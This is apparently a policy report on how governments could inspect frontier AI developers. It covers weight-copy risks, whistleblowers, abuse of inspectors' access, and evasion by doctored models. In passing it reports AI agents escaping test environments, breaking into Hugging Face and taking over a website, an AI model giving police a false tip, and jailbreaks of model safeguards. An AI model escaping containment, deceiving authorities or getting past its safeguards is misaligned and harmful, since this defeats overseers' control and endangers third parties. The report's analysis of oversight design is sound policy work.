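| 20 | 18% | 63% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |

The 1% figure is an assumption, since nobody knows the real one. Holders differ, and a thief will look for the careless ones. If one of the 20 had a 10% chance of a breach and the others still had 1%, the chance of at least one breach in a year would rise from 18% to 26%. Breaches also might not be independent. If all 20 had a 1% chance but used the same faulty software, their breaches would tend to happen in the same years, and the chance of at least one in a given year would be lower than 18%. Even so, a developer that spent heavily on its own security could find that most of the risk came from other people's copies.

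The number of copies could grow quickly, for the reason Abelson and colleagues give in the third step of their argument. If the US government required developers to hand over their weights, it could not easily object when other governments demanded the same as a condition of doing business. Twenty holders would then be realistic, and some might be governments that wanted the model for themselves.

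The comparison also holds for a permanent remote channel, such as a connection that lets officials search a developer's logs or question its internal models whenever they like. The developer would have to keep open a way into its network that it would otherwise close. Anyone who stole an official's password could get in the same way, and an intruder who broke into an agency connected to six developers might reach all six. The developer can already read its own files, but that does little to reduce the risk. Abelson and colleagues apply their argument to unencrypted data too, and mention Chinese hackers who got into Google's database of surveillance targets.

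Inspectors' reports can be dangerous even if model weights never leave the developer's premises. METR and Redwood Research wrote a 61-page report on the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents. A government archive with a similar report on every developer would be a guide to breaking into all of them. Detailed findings could stay on the developer's premises, with the agency keeping only a summary and a digital fingerprint of the full report.

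### Where the comparison weakens

Apple's own services illustrate the main difference. With Advanced Data Protection turned on, Apple doesn't have the keys to a user's photos, so a demand for the photos is a demand to redesign the product. Apple still holds the keys to iCloud Mail. If a court orders it to hand over someone's email, it can do so without weakening anything. An AI developer is in the second position with its training logs, test results and approval emails. It can read them all today, so an investigator only has to ask it to open a file. (The exception is usage logs containing users' private conversations, which raise a privacy problem of their own.)

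AI inspections would also involve far fewer systems. Exceptional access would have to work across millions of apps and phones, for thousands of police forces. An AI inspectorate would deal with perhaps half a dozen developers, whose engineers could work out with officials how each visit should go. Abelson and colleagues say that key escrow works tolerably well in a similar situation, a well-regulated industry in a single country. Frontier AI isn't well regulated yet, but a national inspection law would help make it so.

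Inspectors can also usually wait for access. A detective following a kidnapper may need a message within minutes, so the decryption keys can't be locked in a safe. An official who wants to know whether staff have been using an unsafe model for six weeks can spend a day getting two people to approve the request, provided the developer has to preserve its records in the meantime. Emergencies would need a faster procedure, but officials wouldn't need a copy of a model to order the developer to stop it.

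An inspection visit also takes place in view of the developer, which has the most reason to watch for misuse. The Greek intruders succeeded because nobody at Vodafone was looking. A developer could escort inspectors, supply the computers they use and record every file they open. Secrecy could undo this advantage. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the judges in the Apple case, quote a letter from two members of Congress about Apple's request to discuss the order with American officials. Britain reportedly let Apple brief the vice president, the attorney general and their staff, but not discuss the order further with Congress. An AI developer under a similar order couldn't ask outside experts whether the access was safe. An inspection law should at least let developers disclose the technical form of a demand, even if the reason for it has to stay secret.

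As with encryption back doors, other governments will ask for whatever access the first one gets. But a government can refuse an inspection more easily than it can control who uses a key. A stolen or shared key works from anywhere, while Chinese inspectors can't enter a data centre in Texas unless the United States lets them in.

Visits still carry some risk. An inspector could be a spy or carry an infected device, and every temporary account adds a little complexity. Suppose each supervised visit had a 1 in 2,000 chance of leading to a theft. Four visits a year would then add about 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk, compared with about 1 point for an extra copy of the weights. These numbers are also invented, but visits would have to be several times more dangerous than this to be as risky as a copy.

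Rules that protect a developer's secrets also help it hide things. If its staff operate the computer during an inspection, they can choose what the inspectors see. Inspectors can limit this by choosing files at random and comparing them with digital fingerprints that the developer handed over earlier. They would still learn less than if they could use the system freely, so lawmakers would have to accept some loss of information in exchange for better security.

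### Which designs survive?

The argument against back doors is about particular ways of getting access, so it rules out some inspection schemes and hardly affects others.

| Design | Does it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Government or auditor keeps a usable copy of the weights | No | Each copy is another place to steal the model, and other governments will want one |
| Permanent remote channel into the developer's network | No | An intruder can use it, and one agency's breach could expose several developers |
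| Central archive of detailed security findings | Only with strict limits on what it stores | It would show thieves where developers are weak |
| Regular transfer of fingerprints and compute totals | Yes | The developer sends them out, and they contain little worth stealing |
| Tests of a model on the developer's own machines | Yes | The weights stay where they are |
| Supervised visits to read records and question staff | Yes | The developer can already read the records and can watch the inspectors |

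A sealed copy of the weights is a harder case. Officials might want one if they feared that a developer would delete a model before they could test it. They could encrypt the copy and split the key between a judge, the regulator and the developer, so that a thief would need every part. Abelson and colleagues considered this precaution impractical for the police because of the need for speed. Leaving the sealed copy in the developer's own building would be safer still, and officials could take custody of it there without moving it.

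Of the bills before Congress, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill does worst on this test because it would require developers to give their model weights to the Energy Department. The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators would be easier to defend if they worked on the developer's machines and removed no copies. The July FRONTIER text leaves open whether auditors may see the weights, so lawmakers could require any examination to take place on the developer's machines. Abelson and colleagues asked governments to publish concrete technical requirements so that outside experts could look for weaknesses before a law took effect. Congress could reasonably ask the same of anyone proposing AI inspections.

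## Can whistleblowers replace inspections, or start them?

Supervised visits and tests on a developer's own machines carry less risk than handing over weights, but inspectors learn more if they know what to ask for. Employees could tell them. Experience with corporate fraud and nuclear inspections suggests that lawmakers should not rely on employees instead of inspectors, even though doing so would avoid giving outsiders any new way into a developer's systems. Insiders often supply the first clue, but somebody still needs the power to check it.

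### What insiders know

A test can show what a model can do, but not what managers knew about it or whose advice they rejected. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails that two employees sent to executives months before the Hugging Face break-in, raising concerns that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. In August, OpenAI answered written questions from Representative Greg Casar. House Democrats later wrote in a letter that its answers didn't mention these warnings, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026).

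This account is fairly strong evidence because reporters saw the emails. OpenAI's technical report gives it some indirect support. Sabin (2026) notes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. But only the emails show the company overruling an employee, which is different from missing a technical alert.

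Other warnings last summer were much less specific. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pre-training research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September with a public letter. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and a senior colleague publicly agreed, according to Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that the letter drew more than 100 million views within days and brought three senators with different views on AI together behind one bill. The letter clearly mattered politically, but an inspector could do little with it, because no one can tell from a general warning about the race to build AI which logs to read.

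Leads can also come from outside a company. In May, another group of OpenAI's agents took over a German website. Outside investigators exposed the incident, as *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) points out. OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks before the public did, according to a Reuters report cited in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026).

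### The exit agreements of 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign.

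After Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the clause. Vox then published company documents that contained the clause and his signature. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promise.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using contracts to silence criticism about risks, to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They also said ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks they feared involved nothing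 illegal. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

The signatories offered few details. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint to the New York Times: that Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this but later confirmed that it had run a small test without prior review by the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Until then, the public had only his word against Microsoft's, and no official had a right to look at the records.

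### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it.

OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company told her it had found a pattern of misconduct, but didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the employees' personal phones and found that they had used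 disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs. OpenAI had reason to worry about leaks, since police had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They deny leaking information about new model designs to the press and say they stayed within their job mandates. Korbak says the company told him, but never in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. Balesni was negotiating an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access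 to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked for that access to be removed. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, and disappearing messages may have destroyed some of the evidence that could settle the matter for either side. The known facts don't prove that companies can't police themselves, although Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers and is therefore not neutral, sees the dismissals as proof of this. Whoever is right, other OpenAI employees who read both accounts still won't know how much contact with an outside evaluator is safe.

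### What does the law protect?

California's SB 53 and European Union rules now protect some whistleblowers at AI companies, and a bill in the US Senate would do the same nationwide.

| | Who | What they can report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate | In force since January 2026 |
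| EU whistleblower directive | Current and former staff, contractors and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act | The company's own channel or the authorities; the public in limited cases | Covers the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees working on AI | Breaches of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Managers, federal officials or Congress | Bill |

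SB 53 also makes large developers set up an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem through it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Sayidali and colleagues object that California protects safety warnings only when the danger is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in would have struggled to show a danger that large, but could perhaps have argued instead that OpenAI was ignoring its published framework.

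SB 53 probably wouldn't help the three dismissed researchers. Even if OpenAI dismissed Korbak over his contact with METR, private evaluators aren't on the act's list of recipients for protected disclosures. A law that relied on licensed auditors would need to add them to the list.

The EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025, more than eight months before the directive's protection against retaliation covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. An engineer in San Francisco can probably use the channel, but European employment rules would do little to stop a Californian company from firing that engineer.

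Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the federal bill in May 2025. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the bill's best chance of a vote. The amendment would also cover contractors. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would instead have made the states' bans on retaliation national, according to Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

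### Who exposes corporate fraud?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined who brought to light 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, industry regulators and the media 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7%.

Both sides of the debate over AI inspections can find support in this study. Auditors could see the companies' books but exposed only 10% of the frauds, so access alone isn't enough. But employees exposed only 17%. The study also covers only alleged frauds that became public, so it can't measure how often everyone inside kept quiet.

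Money seems to encourage employees to report fraud. In health care, where people who report fraud against the government can often collect a share of what it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. But of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that, as a result of speaking up, they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

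Since Congress changed the law in 2010, people whose tips to the SEC lead to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of what the agency collects. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. In the last year of that period it received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from just two people, and made awards to 47 people. Awards come years after tips, so the two figures don't cover the same tips, but far fewer than one tip in a hundred earned an award.

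Copying this program for AI would require larger fines. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be $300,000, a small fraction of the equity that Kokotajlo risked. The EU's fines are large enough, but its rules don't give whistleblowers a share. When a tip looks promising, the SEC can also subpoena bank records and question witnesses under oath, powers that most AI regulators lack.

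### How a tip led inspectors to Natanz

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told reporters in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. It's disputed whether the group learned this from its own contacts in Iran or from a foreign intelligence service, so this may not have been whistleblowing in the usual sense. The group also mistakenly described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel. Independent analysts later used satellite pictures to identify it as a probable enrichment plant.

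The IAEA's head had planned to visit Iran in October 2002 but did not go until February 2003. By visiting Natanz, the site identified in the tip, inspectors established that it had a pilot plant with more than 100 centrifuge casings already in place, and underground halls meant for over 50,000 centrifuges.

The exiles also named a workshop in Tehran called Kalaye Electric. Iran said it had made centrifuge parts there but had never tested them with uranium. It let inspectors take samples only in August 2003, after renovating the building. They found enriched uranium particles anyway, and in October Iran admitted to the tests.

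In 2015 the same group announced that it had found a secret enrichment site near Tehran. Outside analysts soon traced its photograph of a vault door to the website of an Iranian company that sells safes. The group had been right about a major secret in 2002 but could still be badly wrong 13 years later, so officials need to judge each tip on its own merits.

### From the tip to the visit

Suppose an engineer's message led the official to suspect that staff have been using an undisclosed model for six weeks. The official would first ask whether the engineer saw the model in use or only heard about it, how serious the danger is, and whether the message contains details that can be checked, such as the model's internal name or the cluster it runs on. The official would then compare these details with records the regulator already holds, such as the developer's compute totals and its last summary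 of internal use.

This sorting, called triage, reduces the number of false tips without eliminating them. Suppose a regulator gets 200 tips a year and 10 are true. If triage keeps 80% of the true ones and rejects 90% of the false ones, 8 true tips and 19 false ones remain. A regulator with a right to inspect can examine all 27, but one without it has no reliable way to tell which 8 are true.

If a tip passes screening, the official would order the developer to preserve its records, then use a subpoena or apply for an administrative warrant. A specific, first-hand tip can justify a warrant. Inspectors would then check the engineer's claims against logs and test results, and test the model itself if necessary.

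Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, American employees can already request an inspection if they believe a violation threatens physical harm. The government must inspect as soon as practicable if it finds reasonable grounds for the request, and otherwise must explain its decision in writing. If the employee asks, it also withholds their name from the employer.

Hiding a whistleblower's name may not be enough at an AI developer, where only five people might know about a project. If inspectors ask for one folder, managers can guess who sent them. Regular inspections would help somewhat to conceal the source, because inspectors could request the folder along with forty others during a scheduled visit. This is a good reason to have routine inspections even if most discoveries come from tips.

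Today, the follow-up to a whistleblower's tip depends on who receives it. The EU's AI Office could test a model within the AI Act's scope, California's attorney general could only subpoena records and testimony, and members of Congress who don't chair a committee can only request information. After the October dismissals, Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions about the researchers and the earlier warnings, with a deadline of 13 November. OpenAI could choose what to leave out of its answers, as the lawmakers believed it had done in August.

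### When nobody can speak up

Some employees have no one they can safely tell. An engineer who gave secret details of a classified AI project to a state attorney general or to METR could go to prison. American intelligence employees can go to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether an urgent complaint is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to Congress. In 2019 the inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back, and Congress received it only after weeks of public pressure.

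Honest employees can also be mistaken. Someone who sees one team switch off a safeguard may not know that another team has added a better one. Whistleblowers need protection for reasonable mistakes, because few people would report anything if they had to be certain first. Because that protection allows for mistaken reports, officials should treat even a sincere report as a lead and give the developer a chance to explain.

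There will also be fewer human witnesses as AI agents take over more of the research, and regulators can't rely on the agents to report problems instead. The Anthropic model that contacted the Philadelphia police, for example, gave them a false tip. Regular checks of logs and compute will have to make up for the missing witnesses.

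## How could access be abused or subverted?

Officials who can open a developer's files may use what they find for other purposes or fail to keep it secret. A developer may also show inspectors something other than its real work. Both have happened in other fields, and the Trump administration's disputes with Anthropic in 2026 give some idea of how a government could pressure an AI company.

### Spies among the weapons inspectors

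After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a commission called UNSCOM to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM had no regular budget, so it relied on governments. They supplied and paid almost all its staff and lent it much of its equipment, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNMOVIC, the body that replaced UNSCOM.

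The United States gained a good deal of intelligence from this arrangement. At UNSCOM's request, the US installed equipment in Iraq to intercept coded radio messages from the security services, which were guarding hidden weapons. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that Washington gave UNSCOM's leaders the parts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. The same services also protected Saddam Hussein. Newspapers reported in January 1999 that information gained through UNSCOM had helped American forces choose bombing targets in Iraq the month before. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that US officials called the intelligence a byproduct of the inspectors' mission.

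Another operation was harder to defend. In 1996 UNSCOM began transmitting pictures from its cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad headquarters. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes a Washington Post report that the American technicians who installed the system had hidden antennas in it to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. UNSCOM reportedly didn't know about the antennas, and the messages were unrelated to its mandate. A White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but wouldn't comment on whether it had kept information from UNSCOM (CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*).

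Iraq banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, before these reports appeared, so the harm done by the spying is easy to overstate. But Arms Control Today wrote that the reports might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility, and the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC at the end of 1999. Inspectors didn't return until late 2002, and UNMOVIC found that Iraq had worked on banned missiles while they were away.

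UNMOVIC tried to avoid the same problem by hiring its own staff on UN contracts and buying most of its own equipment, with money from Iraqi oil sales. Its 270 staff came from 44 countries, and its chairman, Hans Blix, promised to dismiss anyone who spied, according to the Mail & Guardian. Governments could still give UNMOVIC intelligence, but Blix insisted in *Lecture at the fourth training course for future staff of UNMOVIC* (2001) that this had to be "one-way traffic".

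These rules would probably have prevented the hidden antennas, because UNSCOM wouldn't have needed American technicians to run its cameras. They would have done less about the radio intercepts, since a government that helps inspectors can learn a lot from what the inspectors ask it to look for. The rules also left UNMOVIC with less expertise, because only about a quarter of its staff had worked for UNSCOM. The rules were tested only briefly, since the 2003 invasion ended inspections after less than four months.

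An AI inspectorate could copy these rules by employing its own evaluators and accepting tips from intelligence agencies without sharing anything in return. It would have more reason than UNMOVIC to keep those agencies at a distance, because a model that is good at hacking is useful for spying. The United States currently does the opposite by letting the National Security Agency decide which models the government should test.

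### A regulator that lost companies' secrets

Companies listed on American stock exchanges file their results through EDGAR, a system that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs. In 2016 a Ukrainian hacker broke into EDGAR and copied unannounced results. According to the SEC (2019), traders used them to buy and sell shares before at least 157 announcements and made at least $4.1 million. The SEC detected the breach in 2016 but didn't reveal it until September 2017 (Vumetric's *SEC Settles With Two Traders Charged in EDGAR Hacking Case* (2020)).

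The hacker found the results in test filings, which companies could send to check that EDGAR would accept the real ones. Companies didn't have to put real figures in a test filing, but some did. The SEC was therefore storing secrets it didn't need, and the simplest safeguard would have been to keep them out of the system.

The break-ins at wiretapping systems also suggest that a regulator should collect as little as possible, and an AI regulator would have even more reason to do so than a financial one. A stolen training method could help a rival for a year or more, while an earnings figure loses its value to a thief once the company announces it. That is another reason to leave detailed findings on the developer's premises.

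Criminal penalties would deter some inspectors from selling secrets or talking carelessly but do little to deter someone like the EDGAR hacker. The United States charged him in 2019, and a court entered a default judgment against him in 2021 because he hadn't contested the case. A duty to report breaches would be more useful. The July FRONTIER text gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and Congress could give the regulator the same deadline to tell a developer that someone has stolen its information.

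### Washington's two disputes with Anthropic

The first dispute, with the Pentagon, arose because Anthropic wouldn't let the military use its model, Claude, for every lawful purpose. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), on 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, and it refused. On 3 March he declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

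The Pentagon argued that an American company might interfere with its own product, whereas officials have usually worried about sabotage by foreign suppliers. In September a federal appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's argument by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority as saying that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing authorised work.

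In August, Judge Rita Lin in California had reached a different conclusion about a parallel designation under another statute, finding that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against a critic. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she pointed out that the Pentagon had kept trying to work with Anthropic after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. That seems a strong point against the government's account, though officials could have thought Claude was both risky and too useful to give up immediately.

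The second dispute began on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards meant to stop it from helping hackers. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

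The government had several reasons for the export controls. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. A source cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) said officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

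Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. Anthropic later tested the exploit in Amazon's report and found that every model it tried, including several weaker ones, could produce it. The company trained a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to expand officials' early access to future models and to give them computing power for their tests.

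The order may have been a genuine security decision, since the government could point to a specific flaw and withdrew the order after Anthropic had fixed it. But the Commerce Department was using this legal power for the first time. Export-control experts told Reuters that the rules don't cover remote access, which is how most people use these models. The department also skipped the review by other agencies that an export licence would need. Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible, told a House committee that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

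Cooperation didn't protect Anthropic, which had let the government test Fable before the release and, according to a person close to the company, had received the government's approval. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary testing process. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the testing is now voluntary in name only, but accepts that the order against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

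The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever officials restrict a model, and perhaps to let Congress overrule them. Ordinary court review could easily come too late. Judge Lin's first ruling for Anthropic came 23 days after the Pentagon's designation, but the Fable order lasted only 18 days. Anthropic negotiated over that order instead of suing, and the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) suggests that other companies may also find negotiation faster. A developer would need a hearing within days, and the judge would need published criteria to compare the order with.

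The government took both actions without any right to inspect Anthropic, so keeping inspectors out wouldn't protect developers from this kind of pressure. An inspection law could still make the pressure worse if officials could send a team the week after a chief executive criticised the president. Inspecting every developer on the same schedule and requiring written reasons for any extra visit would make that harder. Congress could also forbid agencies from using inspection findings in contract disputes.

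### Could inspectors read users' conversations?

Inspectors would want usage logs to see how staff use an internal model. But developers also store their customers' conversations, in which people discuss illnesses, marriages and legal trouble. Safety measures can add to these records. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. HSF Kramer reports that after the June order the company changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality.

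The US government's collection of phone records shows how far officials can stretch a limited power. The Patriot Act let the FBI demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 a secret court used this provision to approve orders that gave the National Security Agency the call records of millions of people who were not suspected of anything. Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the program in 2013, and two years later a federal appeals court ruled that the act had never authorised it. The secret court's judges had repeatedly approved the program after hearing only the government's side.

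An AI law could do better by letting inspectors see customers' conversations only when a particular inquiry requires it. To find out whether a filter catches questions about biological weapons, for example, inspectors could ask the developer to run an agreed search and report only the totals. Police who want to read a suspect's conversations should get a criminal warrant. Congress has since let the secret court appoint outside lawyers to raise privacy arguments, and an AI law could provide for such lawyers from the start.

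Searches need limits even when a computer does most of the reading. If officials searched 100 million conversations for plans to make a weapon, and the search wrongly flagged 0.1% of the innocent ones, it would flag about 100,000 innocent conversations. If 100 people were planning an attack and the search found 90 of them, fewer than one in a thousand flagged conversations would be dangerous, and somebody would have to read the flagged conversations to find those 90. Removing names would only partly protect people's privacy, because people often mention where they work or who their relatives are.

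### Inspectors who want a job

In 2010 the US Interior Department's inspector general reported that some federal inspectors who checked offshore oil platforms from an office in Louisiana had accepted hunting trips and football tickets from oil companies, mostly before 2007. One had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job there and reported no violations.

AI inspectors would face a similar temptation, since developers can pay far more than a government. An inspector hoping for a job would have a reason to avoid making enemies among senior managers, though this doesn't always lead to leniency, because a developer may prefer to hire someone who is good at finding problems. A law could require inspectors to report any job discussion immediately and stop inspecting that company. It could also require a second team to recheck some of their results. These rules would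 have covered the Louisiana case, but they wouldn't address the bias of an inspector who had trained at a developer and sincerely shared its view of which risks matter.

Large companies can also influence the standards that inspectors apply. After the Fable order, Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to rate the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. Such a scale would have been useful in June, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious a jailbreak was. But a standard written by the largest developers may suit their methods and be expensive for newcomers to meet, so the regulator should publish the draft and ask smaller companies and independent researchers to comment before adopting it.

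The government could also gain too much influence over developers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses "capture" in this sense. RUSI argues that without a common standard, each company has to negotiate access alone, and a company the government has just blacklisted has little power to refuse. Published rules that apply to every developer would help with both kinds of capture, because everyone could see when officials made an exception.

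### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could detect an official emissions test and turn up the pollution controls during it. On the road, some of the American cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Regulators relied on laboratory tests with a fixed procedure, so the company knew in advance what a test would look like.

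Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. After they published their results in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators had threatened not to approve its 2016 models. In 2017 it pleaded guilty in the United States to charges that included obstruction of justice, because employees had destroyed documents.

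The university's researchers didn't need legal powers to test the cars, since anyone can drive one. Outsiders can't use an internal model, so an inspector would need a right to examine it where staff use it. The regulators' threat to withhold approval also mattered, because the road tests alone hadn't produced a confession.

In April 2025, Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 model in LMArena, a popular ranking based on users' votes. Meta had tuned this version for conversation, and it differed from the one people could download. Meta had labelled it experimental, so this wasn't comparable to Volkswagen's fraud, but someone reading the ranking could easily have thought it applied to the released model.

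Inspectors can guard against being given a doctored model by choosing the model themselves and checking that its digital fingerprint matches that of the model in use. They can also vary their tests and compare the results with records of ordinary use. A law should make it a serious offence to knowingly give inspectors a doctored model. These measures would work reasonably well, but only for models that inspectors know about.

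### Work split up or moved abroad

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Some customers split large deposits into smaller ones to avoid these reports, so Congress made that a crime in 1986. An AI law could likewise apply its compute threshold to the combined total of related training runs, including runs by affiliates and contractors, and ban companies from splitting a run to stay below the threshold.

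Under the cash rule, the tax authorities also seized lawfully earned money from small businesses that just happened to make deposits below the limit, until a 2014 policy change largely ended the practice. Developers often divide training into stages for ordinary technical reasons, so an AI rule should punish only deliberate avoidance. A developer unsure whether two runs counted as one could ask the regulator beforehand.

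Moving work abroad is harder to deal with. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International operated through two main companies, one in Luxembourg and one in the Cayman Islands, and for years they had different auditors. Nobody outside the bank had a full view of it. Regulators closed it in 1991 after finding massive fraud. In 1992, banking supervisors from the leading economies agreed that a regulator in each international bank's home country should supervise the whole group.

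An American AI regulator could follow that example by requiring developers to open the records of their foreign subsidiaries, but it still couldn't enter a foreign data centre without the host country's permission. A country could require companies to accept inspections everywhere as a condition of selling their models there, but that would only work against companies that wanted to sell there. A developer that moved both its headquarters and its chips abroad might escape altogether, although it would probably lose staff and access to American chips.

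### What would the safeguards achieve together?

No single rule deals with all these dangers, and each of the main safeguards has a fairly obvious gap.

| Safeguard | What it would help prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limits | Use of findings in contract disputes, ordinary policing or intelligence work | Officials who conceal their real motive |
| Prior review by a judge | Visits without a good reason | Weak claims that nobody is there to challenge |
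| Examination on the developer's premises | Theft of the developer's files from the regulator | What inspectors remember |
| Logs of what inspectors open | Browsing, and later disputes over who saw what | Misuse of a file that an inspector had a good reason to open |
| Criminal penalties for leaks | Careless or paid disclosure by inspectors | Hackers and foreign spies |
| Separation from intelligence services | Inspections that double as spying | Informal requests between officials |
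| Public reporting | Favouritism and quiet political pressure | Whatever the government classifies |

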